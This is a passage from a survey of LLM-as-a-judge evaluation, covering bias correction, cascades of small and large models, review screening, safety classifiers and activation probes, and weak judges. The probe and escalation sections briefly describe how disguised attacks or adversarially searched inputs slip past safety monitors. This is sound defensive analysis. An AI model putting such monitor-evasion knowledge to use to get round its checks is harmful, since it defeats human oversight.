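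Those 200 labels could instead have been used to measure the system directly. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats this simpler method. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are positive. None of the seven judges they tested reached the required level on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini reached it.

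### Prediction-powered inference

A second method corrects the score directly, without estimating the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over all *N* items and adds the average difference between human and judge on the *n* items that people have also labelled:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{judge}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{human}_i-\text{judge}_i)$$

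Suppose people label a random 200 of system A's results and find 120 relevant. The judge marks 102 of those 120 as relevant and 28 of the other 80, for a total of 130. The human average is 0.60 and the judge's is 0.65, so the average difference is −0.05. If the judge also averages 0.65 over all of A's results, adding this difference gives a corrected average of 0.60.

*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) adapts PPI to search. It applies PPI to whole queries, so each item is a query's score under a measure such as DCG, and the method works with graded labels. The confidence interval reflects both the limited number of queries and the spread of the judge's errors. If the judge's predictions are poor, the interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone.

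A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. With a useless judge, λ falls towards zero and only the human labels count. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when people label 200 of A's results and the judge labels an unlimited number. The figures follow from the standard variance formulas:

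| Method | *Se* 0.85, *Sp* 0.65 | *Se* 0.95, *Sp* 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11.3 | ±3.4 |
| PPI | ±6.6 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 | ±3.0 |

With the weaker judge and PPI++, 200 human labels give the precision of about 270 used alone, compared with about 1,000 for the stronger judge. Correction therefore doesn't make a weak judge match a strong one, because both give an unbiased score but the weak judge needs far more human labels to reach the same precision. The number of labels saved depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones, which also limits the saving when the judge is weaker than the systems it scores.

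*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) compared a cheaper and a more expensive judge in this role by estimating how many of the top four results were relevant on a public set of Amazon product searches, with human labels for only 30 queries. The standard error was 4.45 percentage points with human labels alone, 4.10 after adding Claude 3 Haiku's labels for 3,000 more queries, and 3.67 with Claude 3 Sonnet's instead. Haiku's labels reduced the error as much as human labels for about five more queries would have, and Sonnet's as much as about 14. Divekar and Majumder put the cost at $79 for Haiku and $946 for Sonnet. Using Haiku and having people label nine more queries, or 36 results, would have matched Sonnet's error. At a price close to TREC-8's 17 cents a label, this would have cost much less than using Sonnet.

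Their test was easier than most because they dropped products that were only partly suitable. They also applied the method at Amazon to 100 human-labelled queries and 8,400 others, to choose between three versions of a search service in India. A live test with customers later confirmed the choice.

PPI and Rogan–Gladen fail in different circumstances. PPI's labelled sample must have the same mix of items as the rest. If someone reused A's correction of −0.05 for system B, B's score would be 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, five points too high, even though the judge has the same error rates on both systems. Rogan–Gladen gets this case right because it depends on the error rates, not on how many results are relevant. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by changing only the share of positive items. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method was off by as much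 as 0.14. When the sample does match, PPI++ is usually more precise than Rogan–Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this advantage largest for low-quality judges.

### One correction for systems with different error rates

If a judge's error rates are estimated once and used to correct every system's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula, the leaderboard order stays the same, because a higher measured score always gives a higher corrected one. When the judge's errors have put two systems in the wrong order, the correction leaves them that way and widens the gap between their scores.

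In the running example, suppose again that the judge accepts 50% of B's irrelevant results but only 35% of A's. It measures B at 0.675 and A at 0.65. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.65 for B and 0.60 for A, which doubles B's false lead. Using B's own specificity of 0.50 gives the correct estimate for B, (0.675 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.175/0.35 = 0.50.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe real case. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was right more often, by 4.8 percentage points. But the judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, were:

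| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction divides the judge's false gap of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives about −33. Using separate error rates removes the false confidence but leaves an interval too wide to use. PPI++ gives the correct direction, but its interval narrowly excludes the true value.

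Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the systems before sharing a correction. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the models were almost exactly tied and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The same problem arises when a team keeps its old correction for a new version of a system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using software tests as the reference. Applying the old version's error rates to the new one raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of the increase comes from noise in the estimated rates, which dividing by J also magnifies.

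### What separate labels cost

Separate corrections need labelled outputs from every system. Fiedler points out that this doubles the labelling for two models that answer the same questions, because a label for one model's answer can't be reused for the other's. The judge may then save little labelling. With 80 labelled tasks for a pair of agent versions, Li found that adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would have. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so there are few differences for the judge to detect.

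Search evaluation needs fewer human labels, because different systems often return the same passages and can share the labels. A laboratory could have people label the whole pool for a random 30 queries, have a small judge label the pools for several hundred more, and apply PPI++ to each run separately, so that each run's correction comes from its own results. With as many labels per query as in the 2020 track, this would take about 6,300 human labels.

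## When can a small model screen items for a larger model or a person?

A small model can screen if it keeps nearly all the relevant items and still rejects enough of the others to save work. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters have done this in some medical literature reviews but not in others. On standard safety tests, classifiers with under a billion parameters perform nearly as well as much larger ones. The number of relevant items a screener has lost is hard to measure, because normally nobody checks what it discards.

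### Recall and work saved

A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a question. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts of all the records that a database search returns, then read the full text of those they keep. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small models do the first step for three published reviews. Each model rated every record from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the records that reached a threshold. The largest review, on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, had 21,116 records, of which the human reviewers had kept 322. The table gives the results at a threshold of 50, with the last three columns calculated from the sensitivity and specificity:

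| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant records lost | Records left to read | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.5% | 90.3% | 82 | 2,257 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.8% | 79.9% | 33 | 4,469 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 12.7% | 1 | 18,474 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o mini has the highest κ but misses more relevant records than the other models. Its κ is high because it correctly rejects thousands of irrelevant records, which outnumber the relevant ones by 65 to 1. A review team would care that Gemma finds 49 more relevant records than GPT-4o mini but leaves about 2,200 more to read. Llama misses almost no relevant records, but it saves only an eighth of the reading.

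How much a lost record matters also depends on what counts as relevant. The reviewers kept only 25 of the 322 records after reading the full texts, and Gemma kept all 25 even at a stricter threshold of 55. The reviewers later rejected all 33 of the records it lost.

### Cascade arithmetic

In a simple cascade, the second stage sees only what the first stage passes on. If the first stage keeps a share $r_1$ of the relevant items and the second recognises a share $r_2$ of those it receives, the total recall is

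$$R=r_1 r_2\le r_1$$

If the first stage passes on $r_1$ = 0.95 of the relevant items and the second stage keeps $r_2$ = 0.90 of those, the cascade finds 85.5% of the relevant items. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. The first stage can be lenient because the second stage can remove its false positives.

The cost per item is the small model's price plus the share passed on, *p*, times the large model's price:

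$$C=c_{\text{small}}+p\,c_{\text{large}}$$

If the large model costs 30 times as much and 1% of items pass, the cascade costs 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.3 units per item, compared with 30 for the large model alone. When relevant items are rare, *p* depends mostly on the screener's specificity. If 1% of items are relevant and the screener has a sensitivity of 95%, the costs are:

| Specificity | Share passed on | Cost per item |
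|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10.9% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 20.8% | 7.2 |

Even at a specificity of 80%, the cascade costs less than a quarter as much as the large model alone. Lowering the threshold to raise recall is therefore usually worth the extra false positives.

Price is a weak reason to choose a small model when a person reads what it keeps, unless the number of items is enormous. Sciurti and colleagues paid at most $1.93 to screen a whole review with GPT-4o mini, so a model 30 times as expensive would have cost at most about $58. A person working at the TREC-8 assessors' rate of half a minute per label would need about 18 hours to read the 2,200 extra records that Gemma passed on. A larger model would pay for itself if it removed a few hundred of those records without missing additional relevant ones.

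### Model size in systematic reviews

Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, compared three sizes of model on four medical reviews published after the models' training data ended. Each model screened the titles and the abstracts with 515 different prompts. The averages were:

| Model | Parameters | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
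|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 79.5% | 30.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 87.7% | 36.4% | 62.1% |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 83.4% | 48.4% | 65.9% |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The larger Llama model had higher sensitivity and specificity than the smaller one, so its advantage doesn't come only from a more lenient threshold. All three averages are low partly because many of the prompts left out the review's title and selection criteria, but even the prompts with the best F1 lost 28% of the relevant studies. Adam and colleagues estimate the work saved from the share of all records removed, including relevant records removed by mistake, so a screener that loses more relevant studies can appear to save more work.

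Performance can vary more between reviews than between models. At a threshold of 50, Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 91% on Sciurti's review of vitamins and COVID-19 but only 56% on the review of resistant bacteria. The threshold that best separated relevant from irrelevant records was 55 for the first review and 97 for the second. With a separate threshold for each model and review, all three small models had a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 70% on every review. But the researchers chose these thresholds using the human labels for the same records, so a team starting a new review would first have to label a sample.

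*SESR-Eval* (2025), a test on software engineering reviews, also found that size matters little above a certain level. The two smallest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Ministral 8B, did worse than the rest, while the seven best performed similarly. None combined high recall with reasonable precision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 46% of the relevant studies, and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini found 43%. A smaller model may be enough if it is trained on the review itself. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports that a 1.2-billion-parameter model improved greatly and missed few studies after being trained for one review, and suggests using such models as second screeners.

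Research on automated screening commonly aims for 95% recall, which a single human screener may not reach. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people with recent large models on 1,131 records about the social meaning of eye gaze. A single reviewer, a team of four who divided up the records, and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the studies known to be eligible and kept 42% to 45% of the records. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57%. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, which covers 23 medical reviews, the most sensitive human screener found 77.5% of the relevant records in a test set.

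Reviews usually reach higher recall by having two people screen every record. If each person finds 82% of the eligible studies and their errors are independent, together they will find 97%, but in practice they tend to miss some of the same difficult records. Repeating a model run can also help a little. The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and had almost the same recall, but they disagreed on 29 eligible studies. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%.

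Small differences in recall between models are hard to measure because most reviews include few studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on five reviews with 20 to 70 eligible studies each. Llama had higher recall (90% to 100%) than Qwen (77% to 89%), but in the smallest review one missed study changes recall by five percentage points.

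### Safety classifiers in several sizes

Companies also use small models to check prompts and responses for harmful content. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for classifiers that Alibaba released in three sizes. They label content safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The average F1 scores were:

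| Content | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English responses | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual responses | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

The smallest model scores close to the largest (8B) in English but ten points lower on multilingual prompts, mostly because of less common languages. In strict mode, the 8B model scores 2 points higher than the smallest on the English part of the multilingual prompt test and 12 points higher on average across 30 less common languages.

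These averages are inflated for all three sizes because they use whichever mode scored higher on each test. With strict mode on every test, the averages on English prompts would be about 85 for the smallest model and 86 for the largest. The choice of mode can also affect scores more than model size does. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, switching from strict to loose mode raised the smallest model's F1 by 13 points, while moving to the 8B model without changing mode added only 4 or 5.

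Size made even less difference to gpt-oss-safeguard, two classifiers that OpenAI trained from its gpt-oss models. They read a written policy and reason about whether the content breaks it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the original models and with GPT-5:

| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, OpenAI's moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
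|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |

On the first test, training for the task added 12 to 14 percentage points, while using the larger model added at most 3. This may be because the two sizes use similar amounts of computation per token. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat both.

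Other developers report similar results for very small classifiers. *GLiGuard* (2026), with 0.3 billion parameters, comes within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on harmful prompts, and the models that beat it are 23 to 90 times larger. In tests by its developers, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) beat the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on general safety benchmarks.

But classifiers with similar F1 scores can differ in how often they flag harmless prompts, and in a cascade each false alarm adds the cost of a second check. *Exstill* (2026) compares two classifiers whose F1 scores differ by about one point. The one with 1.7 billion parameters wrongly flagged 20.0% of the harmless prompts in a set called PHTest, and the one with 4 billion flagged 9.8%. On a graphics processor, a check takes 26.8 milliseconds with a model of the smaller size and 39.0 with one of the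 larger size, about 1.5 times as long. If cost is proportional to time, a check costs 1 unit with the smaller classifier and 1.5 with the larger. If every flagged prompt then goes to a model that costs 30 units per check, the cascade is cheaper with the larger classifier, at 1.5 + 0.098 × 30 = 4.4 units per harmless prompt compared with 1 + 0.200 × 30 = 7.0. The harmless prompts in PHTest look harmful, so ordinary traffic should produce far fewer false alarms and a smaller saving.

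Good scores on standard tests also don't guarantee that a small classifier will recognise less familiar kinds of harm. *SafePro* (2026) tested models on unsafe instructions for professional work, of the kind an employer might give an AI agent. Large general-purpose models told to act as safety judges were much more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b or the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. *SafePro* attributes the difference to gaps in the small models' specialist knowledge.

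OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade that the company uses itself. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content about sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a larger reasoning model then reviews what they select. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation, so screening content first is useful even for a company with a lot of computing power.

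### Activation probes as a first stage

A probe can require far less computation than even the smallest language model. It is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The model being watched computes them anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

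McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On average, the probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

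The probes are not accurate enough to work alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. A probe used as a first stage can have a much lower threshold. The probes caught far more high-stakes conversations at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, and passing 20% to 40% of conversations to a large model still saves most of the cost of running it on all of them.

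McKenzie and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade, in which a language model checked only the conversations with probe scores closest to the median. For those conversations, the final score was the average of the probe's score and the language model's. This often matched the performance of running the language model on every conversation, with a half to a third of the compute, but no cascade beat running the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, on every conversation. Choosing conversations near the median made sense because half the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were, the conversations near the median would be ordinary, harmless ones, and the language model would check the wrong cases.

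Google DeepMind had to deal with a different problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash against three sizes of Gemini prompted to do the same job. The table shows how often each classifier made a mistake, in per cent:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, disguised attacks |
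|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 |
| New probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The new probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did not need long prompts in training. Among the language models, the smallest was worse than Flash in every column. The largest, Pro, missed more attacks than Flash but raised fewer false alarms, possibly because it applied a stricter definition of an attack.

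Kramár and colleagues then combined the new probe with a language model using two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one as attacks, and the language model decides the rest. With Flash as the language model, sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Such a cascade can beat the language model alone because the probe's confident decisions replace some of the language model's mistakes. However, it misses any attack that scores below the lower threshold.

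The improvement is uncertain, since the error bars mostly overlap. The measure of error also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean higher recall. Kramár and colleagues put the cost at about a fiftieth of running Flash on everything. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if every prompt costs the same, so the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different thresholds. Disguised attacks are the main weakness of the probe as a first stage, since an attack that scores below the lower threshold is never sent to Flash.

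### Escalation by confidence

Cascades often use the small model's confidence to decide which items to pass on. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*, a study of ten medical reviews, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in each decision and sent those below 0.9 to GPT-4.1, which costs five times as much. About 13% of the records went to the larger model, but average F1 rose only from 0.552 to 0.563. Either GPT-4.1 was not much better, or the smaller model was confident in most of its mistakes. Small relevance judges do show this kind of overconfidence.

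Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold from data. Their judges choose the better of two responses or summaries, and people have already judged a calibration set of about 500 pairs. The user picks a maximum rate of disagreement with people, α, and an acceptable chance that the method will fail to keep to it, δ. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold, λ, and works downwards:

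1. Take the calibration pairs on which the judge's confidence is at least λ, and count how often it disagrees with people.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, $\hat R^{+}(\lambda)$, which holds with probability 1 − δ.
3. If the bound is no higher than α, lower λ and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The final threshold is

$$\hat\lambda=\inf\{\lambda:\hat R^{+}(\lambda')\le\alpha\ \text{for all}\ \lambda'\ge\lambda\}$$

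Using an upper bound guards against luck in a small sample. Suppose α is 15% and δ is 10%. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 pairs, the bound is about 13% and the threshold passes. With 5 disagreements in 50 pairs, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is about 18% and the threshold fails.

The method also needs a confidence score that is higher when the judge is right. On one benchmark, Mistral-7B's own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance. Jung and colleagues instead show the model examples of judgments by several people, ask it to judge as each of them would, and average the results. This made confidence more informative for both weak and strong judges.

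On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 trials, although GPT-4 alone agreed with people only 78% of the time. GPT-4 made 17.5% of the cascade's judgments. The cascade left 37% of the pairs unjudged because none of the three models was confident enough. It simulated five people for each judgment, which made it 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once. With one simulated person, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and left 39% of the pairs unjudged.

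The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs are a random sample from the same source as the pairs to be judged. The guarantee still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others. That change is mild compared with the one an attacker would cause by searching for inputs on which the small model is confidently wrong.

A guarantee of agreement is also unsuitable for a screener, because a model that rejects everything can meet it when relevant items are rare. The same statistics can instead limit the share of relevant items missed, but then only relevant items count towards the calibration set. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold misses no more than 5% of relevant items takes at least 59 of them, and 59 is enough only if the screener misses none. If one item in 100 is relevant, people would have to label about 5,900 random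 items to find 59 relevant ones.

### Sampling the discarded items

The direct way to estimate how many relevant items the model discarded is to have people check a random sample of its discards. If the model discarded *D* items and people find *k* relevant ones in a sample of *n*, the estimated number of misses is *Dk*/*n*. Estimated recall is the number of relevant items kept divided by the sum of that number and the estimated misses.

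Reviewers who skip this step can only guess at their recall. Figalová and colleagues confirmed eligibility by reading full texts, but 209 of their 1,131 records never reached that stage, and they couldn't obtain the full texts of another 63. If 5% of the 209 were eligible, the human screeners' recall would fall from about 82.5% to 80%. Figalová and colleagues therefore call their figures "operational" recall.

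When relevant items are rare, users must check a large sample of a screener's discards to verify its recall. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are relevant, and a screener keeps 1,100 items, including 95 of the relevant ones. Its recall is 95%, but its users don't know that. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, they must rule out 11 or more relevant items among the 8,900 discards. They can do this by checking a random sample of about 2,100 discards and finding no relevant items. About three times in four, though, the sample will include at least one of the five relevant items the screener missed, and the users will have to check more even though recall is above 90%.

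If half of the 10,000 items were relevant, a sample of about 200 would usually be enough to show the same thing, because misses would be common enough to count.

Checking the sample of 2,100 items with the large model would use 63,000 units at 30 units per item, more than the 10,000 + 1,100 × 30 = 43,000 units used by the cascade itself. The large model may also miss some of the same items as the small one, which would make the estimated recall too high.

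However, the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of items. For ten million items with the same proportions, about 2,500 checks would serve the same purpose as the 2,100, at a negligible share of the total cost. The sample does have to grow when relevant items are rarer, and if they are ten times rarer, it has to be about ten times larger. Users can reduce it by checking more of the discarded items that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. That helps when most misses are near the threshold, but not when the screener scored them far below it.

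## Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

A model judging search results seldom needs to know much beyond the passage it is given, but a model grading a stronger model's work may not be able to produce the answer itself. It can still judge the answer when the answer is easy to check or when it has a correct one to compare with. Otherwise, it tends to accept strong models' mistakes, and a larger judge may not do much better.

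### Is checking easier than producing?

The main argument for weak judges is that checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factorisation as an example of this "verification asymmetry". If most tasks were like factorisation, a small model could check the work of a much larger one.

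Many tasks have no such shortcut. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from accounting. A company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and must work out what to record for the first nine months. The correct method spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875, of which the company still owes $4,875. To mark an answer, a judge has to do the same work as the model that wrote it. A judge that can't apply the rule has no easy way to tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

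Models often solve the problem themselves even when they are only asked to check an answer. In case studies by Zhou and colleagues, judges tended to write their own solution and compare it with the one they were marking. How well they mark then depends on whether they can solve the problem.

### Questions the judge gets wrong

Krumdick and colleagues tested this dependence directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of the six then acted as judges. In one test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table shows κ with the experts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

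| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: expert reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: own answer as reference | Judge was wrong: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
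| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had got wrong itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Most of GPT-4o's problem was that it lacked the right answer, since an expert reference raised its κ from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions. Those questions are also harder, which might make the answers harder for any judge to mark.

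A judge given a reference answer only has to compare two texts, which small models do fairly well. Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert reference did at least as well as GPT-4o without one, both on questions the judge itself had answered correctly and on those it had not. The comparison is inexact because the two judges got different questions wrong, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same advantage on a shared set of answers.

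The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' κ was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had altered to be wrong. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed they were right, worked nearly as well as the expert references, with a κ of 0.61. That check is necessary because model-written references can be wrong. Of the 40 references written by GPT-4 that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

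Writing and checking each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour. This is slow, but a judge can use one reference answer to mark every model's answer to that question, whereas a human label covers only one answer. The method doesn't work when nobody knows the right answer, which will be more common as models are given harder problems.

Law is another field where AI judges may lack the knowledge they need. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, but the examiners expected more than 90%. A model's grading also differed substantially from the examiners'.

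### A help desk with a 744-billion-parameter judge

Even a very large judge can be unreliable when it is given the right answer. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a support assistant at a Romanian government agency that funds rural development. The assistant runs on a 12-billion-parameter model and drafts solutions to support tickets for staff to carry out. No data may leave the building, so the agency ran a 744-billion-parameter open model on its own machine as the judge. The judge took about nine minutes per verdict and compared the assistant's drafts with how staff had resolved each ticket.

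The first instructions told the judge to compare the assistant's answer with what the human operator did. The assistant has no permission to carry out fixes, so the judge penalised it for only proposing them and reported hallucinations in 60% of cases. After a human check of 20 verdicts uncovered the mistake, the agency rewrote the instructions and started again.

A human audit found about 76% of the first 21 corrected verdicts sound. With so few verdicts, the true share could plausibly be from about 55% to 89%. In one case, the judge failed an answer that matched the real solution almost word for word. Extreme scores were the least reliable. Human readers had already overturned three of the five verdicts in which the judge reported outright disagreement. The highest agreement scores were inflated.

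The judge's scores also did not rise when the assistant improved. After a change to how the assistant retrieved past tickets, its answers included 83% of the key database names in the real solutions, up from 46%. The scores were already near the top of the scale, though, so they had little room to rise. Mușetoiu uses the judge's average scores to decide which applications need work, but requires a person to read a case before anyone acts on a single verdict.

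This judge had about 60 times as many parameters as the assistant, but its size didn't make up for poor instructions.

### Harder problems and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues studied what makes marking difficult when the judge has no reference answer. They used GPT-4o, whose size is unpublished, and 14 other models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then marked a sample of all the models' solutions. A problem counted as hard if the models rarely solved it.

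Problem difficulty mainly affected sensitivity, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. On harder problems, judges rejected more correct solutions because their own solutions were more often wrong. In the hard group, 39% of these wrongful rejections included a mistake in the judge's own solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on specificity, the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected.

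Specificity depended much more on which model had written the solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a smaller but newer and stronger model. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

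Suppose a weak model solves 50% of problems and a strong one solves 80%. The judge accepts 90% of the weak model's correct solutions and 98% of the strong model's, and rejects wrong solutions at the two rates above. Discarding everything the judge rejects raises the weak model's accuracy from 50% to 74%, but the strong model's only from 80% to 83%.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the drop in specificity. Any such mistakes would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, and a judge is right to accept correct answers that were marked wrong. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B also come from the same developer, so they may make some of the same errors. But specificity fell for nearly all judges and in all three subjects, so neither explanation is likely to account for the whole pattern.

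### When a small judge matches a large one

Judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at marking them, but how much better depended on the difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, marking accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, ability made little difference. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and in the other subjects it hardly improved at all.
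- On easy problems, accuracy rose slowly until the judge could solve about 90% of them, and then rose quickly.

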